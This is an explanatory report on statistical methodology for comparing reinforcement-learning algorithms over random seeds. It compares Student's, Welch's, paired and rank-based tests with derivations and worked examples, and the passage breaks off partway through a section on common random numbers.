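# Choosing between Student's, Welch's, paired and Wilcoxon tests when comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms across random seeds

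## How two learning algorithms are compared over random seeds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a game or a simulated robot, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode, such as one game or one attempt at walking.

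Researchers usually support a new learning algorithm by showing that it earns higher returns than an older one on the same task. But the same algorithm, with the same code and settings, earns different returns each time someone trains it, so comparing one training run of each proves little. Researchers therefore train each algorithm several times and apply a statistical test to the two sets of results, though they disagree about which test to use.

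### From a seed to a score

A run is one complete training of one algorithm. It starts from a random seed, a number the researcher gives to the software's pseudorandom generators. The seed fixes the network's initial weights, the noise the agent adds to its actions to explore, and the randomness of the environment, such as a robot's starting position. Small differences at the start can grow because an agent produces its own training data. For example, an agent that happens to find a reward early can learn from it, while another may explore for a long time without finding one.

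Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare testing an algorithm to timing rats in a maze. The algorithm is like a subspecies and each run is like one rat, so a single run is not enough to judge the algorithm. To see how much agents vary, they trained 1,000 with DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each possible action, on Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car must get up a hill. Most agents ended with a return near −450 and a smaller group near −250, so few were close to the mean of about −425.

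Before any test, the researcher reduces each run to a single score. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, ran ten evaluation episodes at regular points during training and averaged each set of ten to get one point on the learning curve. A run's score was the mean of its last ten points, or 100 episodes in all. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), they advised keeping evaluation episodes separate from training ones. Patterson and colleagues mostly average over the whole learning curve rather than only its last points, because they care about the reward an agent earns while it learns. The choice can decide which algorithm wins, because one that learns quickly and then stalls can beat a slower learner on the whole curve but lose to it at the end.

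### What a test computes

Suppose algorithm A scores 100, 110 and 120 in three runs, and algorithm B scores 130, 140 and 150, so B's mean is 30 points higher. The null hypothesis is that the two algorithms do not truly differ and the gap is due to chance variation between seeds. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.

The p-value in this example can be found by counting. If the algorithms were interchangeable, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and all 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. Only the observed division and the same division with the labels swapped give a gap of 30 points, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. By convention, researchers report a difference when the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05. This p-value is above 0.05, but the algorithms may still differ, since three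 runs each may be too few to tell.

The false positive rate is how often a test reports a difference when there is none. With a threshold of 0.05 it should be 5 per cent, provided the test's assumptions hold. When they don't, the rate can be higher, and much of the disagreement over which test to use is about how much higher. Power is how often a test detects a real difference of a given size. With three runs per algorithm, the counting test above has no power at that threshold, because its p-value can't go below 0.10 however good B is. With four runs per algorithm and still no overlap between the two groups' scores, there are 70 possible divisions and the p-value drops to 2/70, about 0.03.

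The relative effect size is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Here each group has a standard deviation of 10, so the relative effect size is 3. Relative effect sizes between real algorithms are often much smaller. Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3, two algorithms for controlling simulated robots, 192 times each on the running task Half-Cheetah, and estimated a relative effect size of 0.93 in favour of SAC. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen TD3 run would beat a randomly chosen SAC run about one time in four.

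### Two false alarms

Statistical tests were rare in reinforcement learning when Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), set out to show how misleading a few runs could be. Of the seven earlier papers they tabulated, five used between three and nine runs and the other two reported only their best few.

In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. They ran it ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and a different seed each time, divided the runs into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves within each group. The two averages were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms. They reported t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, where t is the difference between the means divided by its standard error.

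The caption describes an average t-test "across entire training distribution", meaning along the training curve, rather than one test on ten final scores. A single t-test on ten scores with t = −9.09 would give a p-value of about 0.00002, some eighty times smaller than the published one, whereas averaging t and p separately over many points on the curve could easily produce such a mismatch. An averaged p-value does not have the usual meaning, and neighbouring points on a curve come from the same ten runs, so they add little independent evidence. The figure also presents only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the experiment shows that seeds alone can create a convincing difference but does not estimate how often they do.

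Henderson and colleagues tried three tools on groups of five runs. The first was the ordinary two-sample t-test on final returns. The second was a bootstrap interval for the percentage difference, built by resampling the observed scores with replacement. The third was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. When they compared ACKTR with DDPG, two algorithms for continuous control, on a simulated walker, none of the three showed a significant difference. ACKTR's average was 44 per cent higher, but the bootstrap interval ran from −81 to +112 per cent, and the p-values were 0.334 for the t-test and 0.697 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

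Colas and colleagues rejected the recommendation to use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in 2018 because it cannot establish which of two algorithms is better. They repeated the objection in 2019, noting that it tests whether two distributions are equal, not whether their centres differ. For example, an algorithm that always scores 100 has the same mean as one that scores 0 or 200 with equal chance, but with enough runs the test will tell them apart. The two tests also disagree in Henderson and colleagues' own tables. For TRPO against PPO, a related algorithm, on HalfCheetah, the t-test gave a p-value of 0.067 and Kolmogorov–Smirnov gave 0.036. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the t-test gave 0.033 and Kolmogorov–Smirnov gave 0.209. A researcher who chose between the tests after seeing these results could claim a significant difference on both tasks.

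The second false alarm comes from a teaching example in which Colas and colleagues (2018) compared two unnamed algorithms on Half-Cheetah, with five seeds each. The first looked better, and the 95 per cent confidence bands around the two learning curves barely overlapped. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have unequal variances, gave p = 0.031. The bootstrap interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points, excluded zero, so both methods favoured the first algorithm.

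Both were DDPG, in the same implementation. The tests had compared an algorithm with itself and reported a difference.

Unlike the test on the TRPO split, this one was done properly, with one score per run. A false positive should occur in about one of every twenty such tests, so a single case does not show that Welch's test is faulty. Colas and colleagues then estimated the false positive rate by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of one DDPG variant into two groups. With five seeds per group, the rate for Welch's test was somewhat above the nominal 5 per cent.

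### Why a run counts once

Evaluation episodes from one training run are not independent observations of the algorithm, because they all use the same trained network. Researchers are tempted to count them separately because episodes take little compute compared with training, so it is easy to run many. But if a run got a bad seed, a hundred more episodes will measure its bad result more precisely and won't show what another seed would have produced.

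Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, separated the variation between trained agents from the variation between games played by one agent. They trained agents from ten seeds for each of several algorithms on five Atari video games and had every trained agent play 100 games. Sometimes the ten agents had similar spreads of scores, so most of the variation was between games played by one agent. In Space Invaders, the scores had two peaks only when they pooled all ten agents' scores.

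The cost of ignoring this follows from a short formula. Suppose a researcher has *k* runs with *m* episodes each, that the true average return varies between runs with variance σ²(run), and that returns vary between episodes of one run with variance σ²(episode). The variance of the overall mean is

σ²(run)/*k* + σ²(episode)/(*k* × *m*).

More episodes shrink only the second term. With ten runs of 100 episodes each, and a standard deviation of 100 points both between runs and between episodes within a run, the overall mean has a standard error of about 32 points. A researcher who treats the 1,000 returns as independent will calculate about 4.5. Every difference then looks about seven times larger relative to its noise than it is, so a gap that seed variation could easily produce can look like overwhelming evidence that the algorithms differ.

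Berrueta, Pinosky and Murphey (2023), in *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning*, used episodes as the samples in some tests and seeds in others. They compared MaxDiff, their new method that pushes an agent to spread its experience widely over possible states, with SAC and a planning method called NN-MPPI, using ten seeds per method. In the standard experiments, where the environment resets after every episode, they ran each of the ten final policies for 100 episodes and applied Welch's test to the 1,000 returns per method. Nearly every comparison gave p < 0.001. In the experiments where an agent had to learn in one uninterrupted attempt, they applied the same test to ten values per method.

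The test on 1,000 returns can show that these ten MaxDiff policies, given new starting positions, would on average outperform those ten SAC policies, which matters to someone choosing which set to deploy. It cannot show that MaxDiff would win again if someone trained both methods from new seeds, which is what a claim about the algorithm means. Berrueta and colleagues report that MaxDiff's performance hardly varied between seeds on one swimming task. This is only limited reassurance, because NN-MPPI varied a good deal on the same task, and the uncertainty of a difference includes the variation of both methods.

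None of this makes their conclusion wrong. With only ten values per method, all their comparisons of distance travelled still gave p < 0.001, and the comparisons of return gave p-values up to 0.0154, so large effects can be detected with samples this small. A simple fix for the other experiments is to average each policy's 100 returns into one score, then test the ten scores from one method against the ten from the other.

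Some recent papers, such as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) on reinforcement learning for language models, explicitly treat training seeds as "the units of replication". That paper warns that its 200 evaluation questions do not count as 200 independent seeds.

### Independent and paired designs

Once each run has a single score, the researcher has to decide whether the runs of one algorithm correspond to the runs of the other. In an independent design, the two algorithms run on unrelated seeds, and the test compares the two groups of scores. In a paired design, each run of one algorithm shares its seed, or some other source of randomness, with a run of the other, and the test uses the differences within pairs. If algorithm B beats algorithm A by about ten points on every seed, the differences vary little even when the scores themselves range over hundreds of points.

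Results from shared seeds do not have to be analyzed as pairs. Henderson and colleagues used one set of seeds for all their experiments and applied tests for independent samples. Their choice of tests discarded information only if a shared seed makes two different algorithms do well or badly together, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Some of the tests compare mean scores. Others rank the scores, or the differences within pairs, from smallest to largest, so one disastrous run affects the result only through its rank, however low its score.

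| | Compares means | Compares ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent design | Student's t-test, Welch's t-test | Wilcoxon rank-sum test (also called Mann–Whitney U) |
| Paired design | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |

Student's and Welch's tests share a cell because they differ only in one assumption: Student's requires the two algorithms' scores to have equal variances.

### Who prefers what

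The best-known position is that of Colas and colleagues, who regard runs of two algorithms as independent and unpaired. After simulating several tests, they recommend Welch's t-test, with a significance threshold below 0.05 as a safety margin.

Patterson and colleagues argue for pairing algorithms by seed. A seed may give an agent a difficult starting state that affects all its later learning, and comparing both algorithms on that seed removes the bad luck from the comparison. They describe the paired t-test as more powerful than checking whether two confidence intervals overlap. Several papers from 2026 pair by seed without using a t-test. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), on agents that learn one task after another, uses seven shared seeds and a sign-flip test, which compares the observed mean difference with the means from all 128 ways of assigning plus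 and minus signs to the seven differences.

A third group of papers uses rank-based tests. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compares methods that learn with an expert's help, using 50 or 100 seeds per method. It uses the Mann–Whitney test because some seeds crash early and one algorithm's scores have several peaks. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test by default in place of the paired t-test when the differences may not be normally distributed. *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) also belongs to the group that pairs runs, since it applies the signed-rank test to seven matched seeds.

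The fourth position, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues set out in 2021, puts intervals and robust averages ahead of tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises their proposal as reporting the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) with a bootstrap interval around it. In practice, people mix the positions. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* reports interquartile means next to its Mann–Whitney tests, and *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* prints a bootstrap interval beside each sign-flip p-value.

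## Testing independent runs with Student's or Welch's t-test

For independent runs, the choice of a test of means is between Student's t-test, which dates from 1908, and Welch's t-test, which B. L. Welch developed for unequal variances in papers of 1938 and 1947. Several statisticians recommend Welch's test for comparing two groups in any field.

### The argument of Colas and colleagues

Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired because a seed is a source of noise, not a setting to tune, so every run should get a new one. The third run of SAC and the third run of TD3 are then connected only by the order in which they were listed.

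In 2018 Colas and colleagues wrote that the equal-variance assumption "rarely holds" between two different algorithms, such as DDPG and TRPO. In the course slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, Sigaud calls the assumption false for two reinforcement-learning algorithms and tells students to use Welch's test.

The one pair of algorithms they ran many times gives this claim only mild support. With 192 runs each, SAC's scores had a standard deviation of 1,313 and TD3's 1,508, a ratio of 1.15. If scores were normal and the true variances equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time.

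The recommendation to use Welch's test holds even when the variances don't differ much. In their simulations, Welch's test always had a slightly lower false positive rate than Student's and, except with very few runs, about the same power. Using it therefore does little harm if the variances are equal. How much worse Student's test does when they are unequal depends on the number of runs, and the formulas show why.

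### Deriving the two statistics

Suppose algorithm 1 has N₁ runs and its scores have true variance σ₁², while algorithm 2 has N₂ runs and true variance σ₂². The mean of N₁ independent scores has variance σ₁²/N₁. Since the two sets of runs are also independent of each other, the variances of the two means add up, and the difference between the means has variance

σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂.

If a shared seed made two runs alike, the variance of the difference in means would include a covariance term, which paired tests can take into account. Both Student's and Welch's t-tests divide the observed difference by its standard error, an estimate of the square root of this variance, but they calculate that estimate differently.

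Student's test assumes that σ₁² and σ₂² are one and the same σ². The variance of the difference becomes σ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), and the runs of both algorithms can help to estimate σ². With s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations of the observed scores, the pooled variance is

sₚ² = [(N₁ − 1)s₁² + (N₂ − 1)s₂²] / (N₁ + N₂ − 2),

and the statistic is

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √[sₚ²(1/N₁ + 1/N₂)].

If the scores are normal and the variances are equal, this t follows a known distribution exactly, even with two or three runs. The distribution is bell-shaped, and its width depends on the degrees of freedom, N₁ + N₂ − 2, which measure how much information the variance estimate is based on. With fewer degrees of freedom, its tails are fatter, so t must be larger to reach significance.

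Welch's test estimates each variance from its own algorithm's runs:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂).

Researchers can't look up an exact distribution for this t, because its denominator combines estimates of two unknown variances. Statisticians call this the Behrens–Fisher problem. The usual solution, due to Welch and F. E. Satterthwaite, approximates the combined estimate as a single variance estimate and chooses the degrees of freedom so that the two have the same variance.

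For normal data, a variance estimate with mean *m* and ν degrees of freedom has variance 2*m*²/ν. The term s₁²/N₁ has mean σ₁²/N₁ and N₁ − 1 degrees of freedom, so its variance is 2σ₁⁴/[N₁²(N₁ − 1)]. The other term works the same way. Adding the two variances, setting the sum equal to 2(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)²/ν and solving for ν gives the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, with the observed standard deviations in place of the unknown true ones:

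ν = (s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)² / { s₁⁴/[N₁²(N₁ − 1)] + s₂⁴/[N₂²(N₂ − 1)] }.

The result is usually not a whole number, which software handles without trouble.

For the six invented scores from the start of the report, counting the ways to relabel them gave a p-value of 0.10 for a 30-point difference in means. Both standard deviations are 10, so the standard error is √(100/3 + 100/3) = 8.16 and t is 30/8.16 = 3.67. Student's and Welch's tests both have four degrees of freedom here and give p = 0.02. The p-value is smaller only because these tests assume that the scores are normal, and three runs per algorithm are too few to check that.

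The formula for the t statistic printed in the 2019 paper by Colas and colleagues is wrong, so code that copies it will give incorrect results. It divides the difference between the means by the pooled standard deviation but omits the factor √(2/N) from the denominator, where N is the number of runs per algorithm. The result is the relative effect size, which is smaller than the real t by a factor of 2.2 with ten runs per algorithm. The paper also mentions the t-test function in SciPy, a Python library, which computes the statistic correctly.

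### Equal numbers of runs

When both algorithms have N runs, the pooled variance is (s₁² + s₂²)/2. Multiplying it by 2/N gives (s₁² + s₂²)/N, which is the quantity under the square root in Welch's formula. The two t statistics are therefore identical, however much the variances differ.

Only the degrees of freedom differ. Student's test always has 2(N − 1). Welch's formula reduces to

ν = (N − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴),

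which equals 2(N − 1) when the two observed standard deviations are equal and falls towards N − 1 as one of them comes to dominate. For five runs per algorithm, the effect on the value that t must exceed for p < 0.05 is as follows.

| Ratio of the observed standard deviations | Welch's degrees of freedom | Welch's threshold for t | Student's threshold for t (8 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
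| 1 | 8.0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 1.15 | 7.9 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

At the ratio of standard deviations measured for SAC and TD3, the choice of test makes no practical difference. Even at a ratio of 4, the false positive rate of Student's test stays fairly close to the nominal rate. *The unequal variance t-test is an underused alternative to Student's t-test* (Ruxton, 2006) reprints simulation results for normal data with a nominal rate of 5 per cent. At that ratio, with 11 observations in each group, the false positive rate was 6.4 per cent for Student's test and 5.4 per cent for Welch's. With 25 in each group, the rates were 5.2 and 4.8 per cent.

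Most papers train every algorithm on the same number of seeds, in which case unequal variances have little effect on either test. A paper should still report which test it used, because a t statistic between the two tests' significance thresholds is significant by only one of them.

### Unequal numbers of runs

When the numbers of runs differ, pooling does real damage. In large samples, the quantity that Student's test uses as the variance of the difference comes to

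σ₁²/N₂ + σ₂²/N₁,

whereas the true variance is σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂. Pooling has the effect of dividing each algorithm's variance by the other algorithm's number of runs. With equal numbers the swap changes nothing. With unequal numbers, an algorithm that has few runs and variable scores gets credit for the many runs of its rival, and the standard error comes out too small.

Suppose one algorithm has 20 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, and another has 5 runs with a standard deviation of 2. The true variance of the difference in means is 1/20 + 4/5 = 0.85, so the true standard error is 0.92. The pooled variance is on average (19 × 1 + 4 × 4)/23 = 1.52, which gives Student's test a standard error of about √(1.52 × 0.25) = 0.62. At the 5 per cent level, the difference is significant under Student's test when it exceeds 2.07 of these estimated standard errors, or about 1.38 true standard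 errors. If the two algorithms have the same mean, a normally distributed difference exceeds that threshold about 17 per cent of the time. The actual false-positive rate is nearly 19 per cent, because the pooled variance varies from sample to sample and this calculation fixes it at its average.

If the observed standard deviations were 1 and 2 and the observed difference were 1.4, Student's test would give t = 2.27 with 23 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. Welch's test would give t = 1.52 with 4.5 degrees of freedom and p = 0.20. The low degrees of freedom are appropriate because nearly all the uncertainty comes from five runs.

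If the algorithm with 20 runs is the more variable one, the standard error in Student's test is too large, so the false positive rate drops to about 0.5% and the test misses many real differences.

Adding runs does not help if the ratio between the group sizes stays the same. With 200 runs against 50 and the same two standard deviations, Student's test still has a false positive rate of about 18 per cent. Minitab's technical paper *2-Sample t-Test* also reports that, when sample sizes differ, Student's test is sensitive to unequal variances "regardless of how large the samples are".

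This can easily happen in reinforcement learning, because someone else has often already trained the baseline. Colas and colleagues published the learning curves of all 192 of their SAC runs, and a researcher whose new algorithm takes a lot of compute might compare five runs of it with those 192. If the new algorithm's scores had the same mean as SAC's but twice the standard deviation, Student's test would give a false positive about 30 per cent of the time.

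Simulations with random normal data agree with these calculations. In the results that Ruxton reprints, with groups of 11 and 21 and standard deviations of 4 and 1, the false positive rate was 15.5 per cent for Student's test and 5.1 per cent for Welch's. When the larger group had the larger standard deviation, the rates were 1.2 and 4.6 per cent. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2009), in *Hazards in Choosing Between Pooled and Separate-Variances t Tests*, drew 50,000 pairs of samples for each condition. With groups of 10 and 60, and a standard deviation 1.8 times larger in the small group, Student's rate reached almost 19 per cent while Welch's stayed close to 5. With the same group sizes, a standard deviation only 10 per cent larger in the small group raised Student's rate to about 7 per cent.

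### A worked example: two variants of DDPG

Colas and colleagues (2018) compared two variants of DDPG on Half-Cheetah, one that explores by adding noise to the agent's actions and one that adds noise to the parameters of its network. With five seeds each, the action-noise variant had a mean score of 3,523 (standard deviation 1,341), and the parameter-noise variant had a mean score of 4,905 (standard deviation 990).

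The difference in means is 1,382. The squared standard deviations are 1,798,281 and 980,100, which sum to 2,778,381. Dividing by the five seeds and taking the square root gives a standard error of 745, so t = 1382/745 = 1.85. Welch's degrees of freedom are 4 × 2,778,381² / (1,798,281² + 980,100²) = 7.4, and the two-sided p-value is 0.10, which matches the paper. Student's test has the same t with eight degrees of freedom and gives the same p-value to two decimal places. The parameter-noise variant scored almost 40 per cent more on average, but five seeds were not enough to rule out chance.

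Colas and colleagues then asked how many seeds would be enough. They calculated that if the true difference were 1,382 and the standard deviations were as observed, the test would miss the difference 51 per cent of the time with five seeds and 19 per cent of the time with ten. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. The two-sided test that gave the p-value of 0.10 would miss it about two-thirds of the time with five seeds and about 30 per cent of the time with ten.

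With ten seeds each, the means were 3,690 and 5,323 and the standard deviations were 1,086 and 1,454. The difference in means is 1,633 and its standard error is √[(1,086² + 1,454²)/10] = 574, so t is 2.85 with 16.7 degrees of freedom and the two-sided p-value is 0.011.

The paper reports 0.0037 instead. Rounding in the summary statistics cannot explain the gap, because a p-value of 0.0037 would need a t of about 3.4. A one-sided test cannot explain it either, because it would give 0.006. Either the p-value or one of the printed means or standard deviations must be wrong. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level with either p-value. But Colas and colleagues advise a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when scores may not be normal, and they suspected that the action-noise variant's scores had two peaks. The printed p-value is below 0.01, but the recomputed one is slightly above it.

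The example also shows how unstable standard deviations are in small samples. With five seeds, the action-noise variant had the larger standard deviation by a third, but with ten seeds the parameter-noise variant did, again by a third.

### Where Student's test is better

Student's test is exact when scores are normal and variances are equal, while Welch's test is only an approximation. This matters most with very few runs. Colas and colleagues (2019) simulated normal scores with equal variances and a relative effect size of 2. With three runs per algorithm, Student's test detected the difference between the algorithms 47.3 per cent of the time, and Welch's test detected it 37.0 per cent of the time.

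Welch's test loses power because it usually has fewer degrees of freedom. Two algorithms with the same true variance will seldom have the same observed variance, especially over three runs, and Welch's formula lowers the degrees of freedom when the observed variances differ. With three runs each, Student's test always has four degrees of freedom and needs a t of 2.78 for significance, while Welch's has between two and four and needs a t between 2.78 and 4.30. The difference in power shrinks quickly with more runs. With five runs per algorithm, power was 78.8 per cent for Student's test and 77.1 per cent for Welch's, and with ten runs it was about 99 per cent for both.

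Student's test keeps its advantage for longer when the numbers of runs are unequal. With 20 runs against 5, as before, but equal standard deviations, Student's test has 23 degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.07. Welch's has about 6 and a threshold of 2.43, because it estimates the smaller group's variance from its 5 runs alone. For a relative effect size of 1.5, Welch's test has roughly 70 per cent power, compared with roughly 80 for Student's. In a simulation study for ecologists, Kikvidse and Moya-Laraño (2008) found that the t-test for unequal variances "unexpectedly lost power" with samples of uneven size. Ruxton, however, cites several studies that found similar power for the two tests even under equal variances. Both findings can be right, since the loss depends on how small the smaller group is.

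Student's test is easiest to justify when the null hypothesis itself implies equal variances. Suppose a researcher rewrites an algorithm's code to make it faster and wants to check that its scores are unaffected. If the rewrite changed nothing, both sets of scores come from one distribution and have equal variances, so Student's test has the right false positive rate for any number of runs in each set, provided the scores are roughly normal. Two different algorithms may have unequal variances even if their mean scores are equal. Ruxton recommends Welch's test unless there are logical, physical or biological reasons to expect identical variances.

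### Testing the variances first

Statisticians no longer widely recommend testing whether the variances differ, then using Student's test if they seem equal and Welch's if they do not, according to *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances* (Zimmerman, 2004). Some textbooks and software packages still recommend this procedure.

One reason is that the preliminary test often misses unequal variances when there are only a few runs. The classical F-test compares the ratio of two observed variances with what chance would produce. With five runs per algorithm and one true standard deviation twice the other, it detects the difference only about one time in five, even if the scores are perfectly normal. Otherwise, the researcher would go on to use Student's test despite the unequal variances. Equal variances can also look unequal by chance. When Zimmerman and Zumbo drew samples of 8 and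 12 from two populations with identical variances, many of the ratios between the sample standard deviations were far enough from 1 to suggest a difference. They found that such errors were common with samples of up to about 20 and rare with samples of 100.

Ruxton, citing earlier simulations, reports that using a preliminary test for equal variances to choose between Student's and Welch's t-tests controls false positives less well than always using Welch's test.

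The preliminary test also adds a choice that can decide the outcome. *Preliminary Testing* gives an example in which SPSS and Minitab lead to different conclusions from the same multiple-choice exam scores. Both use Levene's test, which compares how far the scores in each group lie from the group's centre, but SPSS measures distance from the mean and Minitab from the median. Using the mean, Levene's test gave p = 0.030, which led to Welch's test, and Welch's test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.051). Using the median, it gave p = 0.071, which led to Student's test, and Student's test found a significant difference (p = 0.046).

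Running both t-tests and reporting whichever is significant is even worse. Zimmerman and Zumbo also simulated this, with 10 observations in one group, 60 in the other, and a standard deviation 10 per cent larger in the small group. Welch's test alone had the correct false positive rate of 5 per cent, Student's had 7 per cent, and reporting whichever was significant gave 8 per cent. The two tests seldom disagree when the groups are the same size, so this problem rarely arises.

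The same temptation to pick the test with the smaller p-value exists between any two tests. In *The Latent Bridge*, a paper on AI agents that play video games, Li and Shi (2026) report p = 0.01 by the Mann–Whitney test and p = 0.06 by Welch's for one comparison on Ms. Pac-Man. Reporting both lets the reader judge. It is safer to name the test before training begins. In *Robust tests should be the default, not the backup*, Höfler (2026) makes a similar argument for tests that also resist outliers, and warns that adding such a test after looking at the data leaves the researcher with several results and no rule for choosing between them.

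### Welch's test as a general default

Ruxton surveyed 130 papers in the journal *Behavioral Ecology* and counted 67 uses of Student's test and 9 of Welch's. Ruxton recommended always using Welch's test, arguing that it performs as well as Student's or better whenever the data are normal. Delacre, Lakens and Leys gave psychologists the same advice in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (2017, corrected in 2022). A companion blog post, *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test*, bases this advice on cases where both the sample sizes and the variances are unequal.

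Critics of this advice have found that Welch's test gives too many false positives when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. Curtis (2024), studying links between rare genetic variants and psoriasis, found this problem and a systematic bias in data that follow a Poisson distribution, which is typical of counts of rare events. de Winter (2025), in supplementary data for a paper arguing that psychologists should not default to Welch's test, also reports too many false positives under these conditions, but finds that the test keeps its intended false positive rate when the data are normal.

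de Winter's other objection is to the null hypothesis. Two populations with equal means and unequal variances are often implausible, because groups that differ in variance usually differ in mean too. If so, the situation in which Student's test gives false alarms hardly ever occurs. The premise fits reinforcement learning rather well, since two different algorithms will almost never have exactly the same mean score. But researchers want to know which algorithm is better, and not only whether there is some difference. When the true difference is tiny, a test behaves almost as it does when there is none. In the example with 20 runs against 5, Student's test would name the slightly worse algorithm as the better one in about 9 per cent of comparisons, where a sound test would do so in 2.5 per cent. That mistake is as harmful as an ordinary false positive.

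The criticisms based on skewness are harder to dismiss, because returns in reinforcement learning are often skewed. But they concern unequal group sizes, as does the main weakness of Student's test. Unlike a geneticist studying a rare variant, a reinforcement-learning researcher can choose the group sizes. Training both algorithms the same number of times makes Student's and Welch's t statistics identical. If the two sets of scores are skewed in the same way, it also lets much of the skewness cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. If the budget or a set of published baseline runs makes equal numbers impossible, Welch's test is the better choice, though its degrees of freedom may come almost entirely from the smaller group.

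## Matching runs by seed and testing the differences

Student's and Welch's tests treat the effect of a run's seed as noise. Testing the differences between runs that share a seed removes that noise, provided the seed affects both runs equally.

### The case for pairing

The argument of Patterson and colleagues that pairing removes the bad luck of a difficult start state applies equally to an unlucky set of initial weights. To make it precise, suppose that algorithm A's score on seed *i* is

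*a* + *sᵢ* + noise,

and algorithm B's score is

*b* + *sᵢ* + separate noise.

Here *a* and *b* are the true means and *sᵢ* is the effect of seed *i* on both scores. Subtracting the first score from the second removes *sᵢ* and leaves *b* − *a* plus the difference between the two noise terms.

If the seed shifts both algorithms' scores by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and independent noise in each run has a standard deviation of 20, single scores have a standard deviation of about 45. The difference between one run of each algorithm then has a standard deviation of about 63 points if the runs use different seeds and 28 if they share a seed.

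This model assumes that bad luck lowers both algorithms' scores by the same amount. If a hard start lowers A's score by 50 points and B's by only 10, because B explores better, subtracting the scores leaves a 40-point distortion in the difference. If the two algorithms use networks of different shapes, the same seed gives them unrelated initial weights, so there may be no shared luck to remove.

Patterson and colleagues compare the paired t-test with the overlap check, which is a weak alternative. With ten runs per algorithm and equal standard deviations *s*, the two 95 per cent intervals separate only when the gap between the means exceeds about 4.5 × *s*/√10. Welch's test needs a gap of about 3.0 × *s*/√10, and a paired t-test needs about 3.2 × *s*/√10 even if the seeds have no common effect. The paired test therefore needs a smaller gap than the overlap check whether or not the seeds matter,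 so it is more useful to compare it with Welch's test.

### The paired t-test

For each of *n* seeds, let *dᵢ* be B's score minus A's. The paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on these differences, with the null hypothesis that their true mean is zero:

t = mean(*d*) / (*s_d*/√*n*),

where *s_d* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences. The statistic has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of the differences equals the difference between the two means, so pairing does not change the estimated gap between the algorithms. It changes only the standard error.

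The variance of a difference between two random quantities is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when seeds that are good for one algorithm tend to be good for the other. Dividing by *n* gives the variance of the mean difference. If both algorithms' scores have the same standard deviation σ, and ρ is the seed-level correlation, the formula becomes

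2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*.

A correlation of 0.5 between matched runs halves the variance of their difference, which reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of independent runs. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it as much as using ten times as many independent runs.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, paired runs by seed in a simulated economy where a government agent learns to set taxes. Sharma trained the agent with and without the option of paying a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. When the government's objective combined output and equality, the option lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The paired 95 per cent interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. The correlation between the Gini coefficients of paired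 runs was 0.96.

The paired t-test does not assume equal variances in the two groups, according to the manual for GraphPad's statistics program Prism. It requires only that the differences be roughly normal, though this matters a good deal in small samples.

Sharing seeds also affects the results of Welch's test, which leaves out the covariance between matched runs. If the correlation is positive, the test's standard error is too large, so it keeps false positives below the nominal rate but misses more real differences. With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the false positive rate is only about 1 per cent. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard error is too small and the rate rises to roughly 10 per cent.

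### Common random numbers

Researchers who simulate queues, factories and warehouses have used the same idea for decades under the name common random numbers. To compare two ways of staffing a shop, for example, they run both on the same simulated stream of customers, so that neither benefits from an easier set of customers.

There is a simple argument for why this usually works. Suppose the results of two policies, *f* and *g*, both increase with some random input, such as the number of customers. Take two independent draws of the input, *X* and *Y*, and consider the product

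[*f*(*X*) − *f*(*Y*)] × [*g*(*X*) − *g*(*Y*)].

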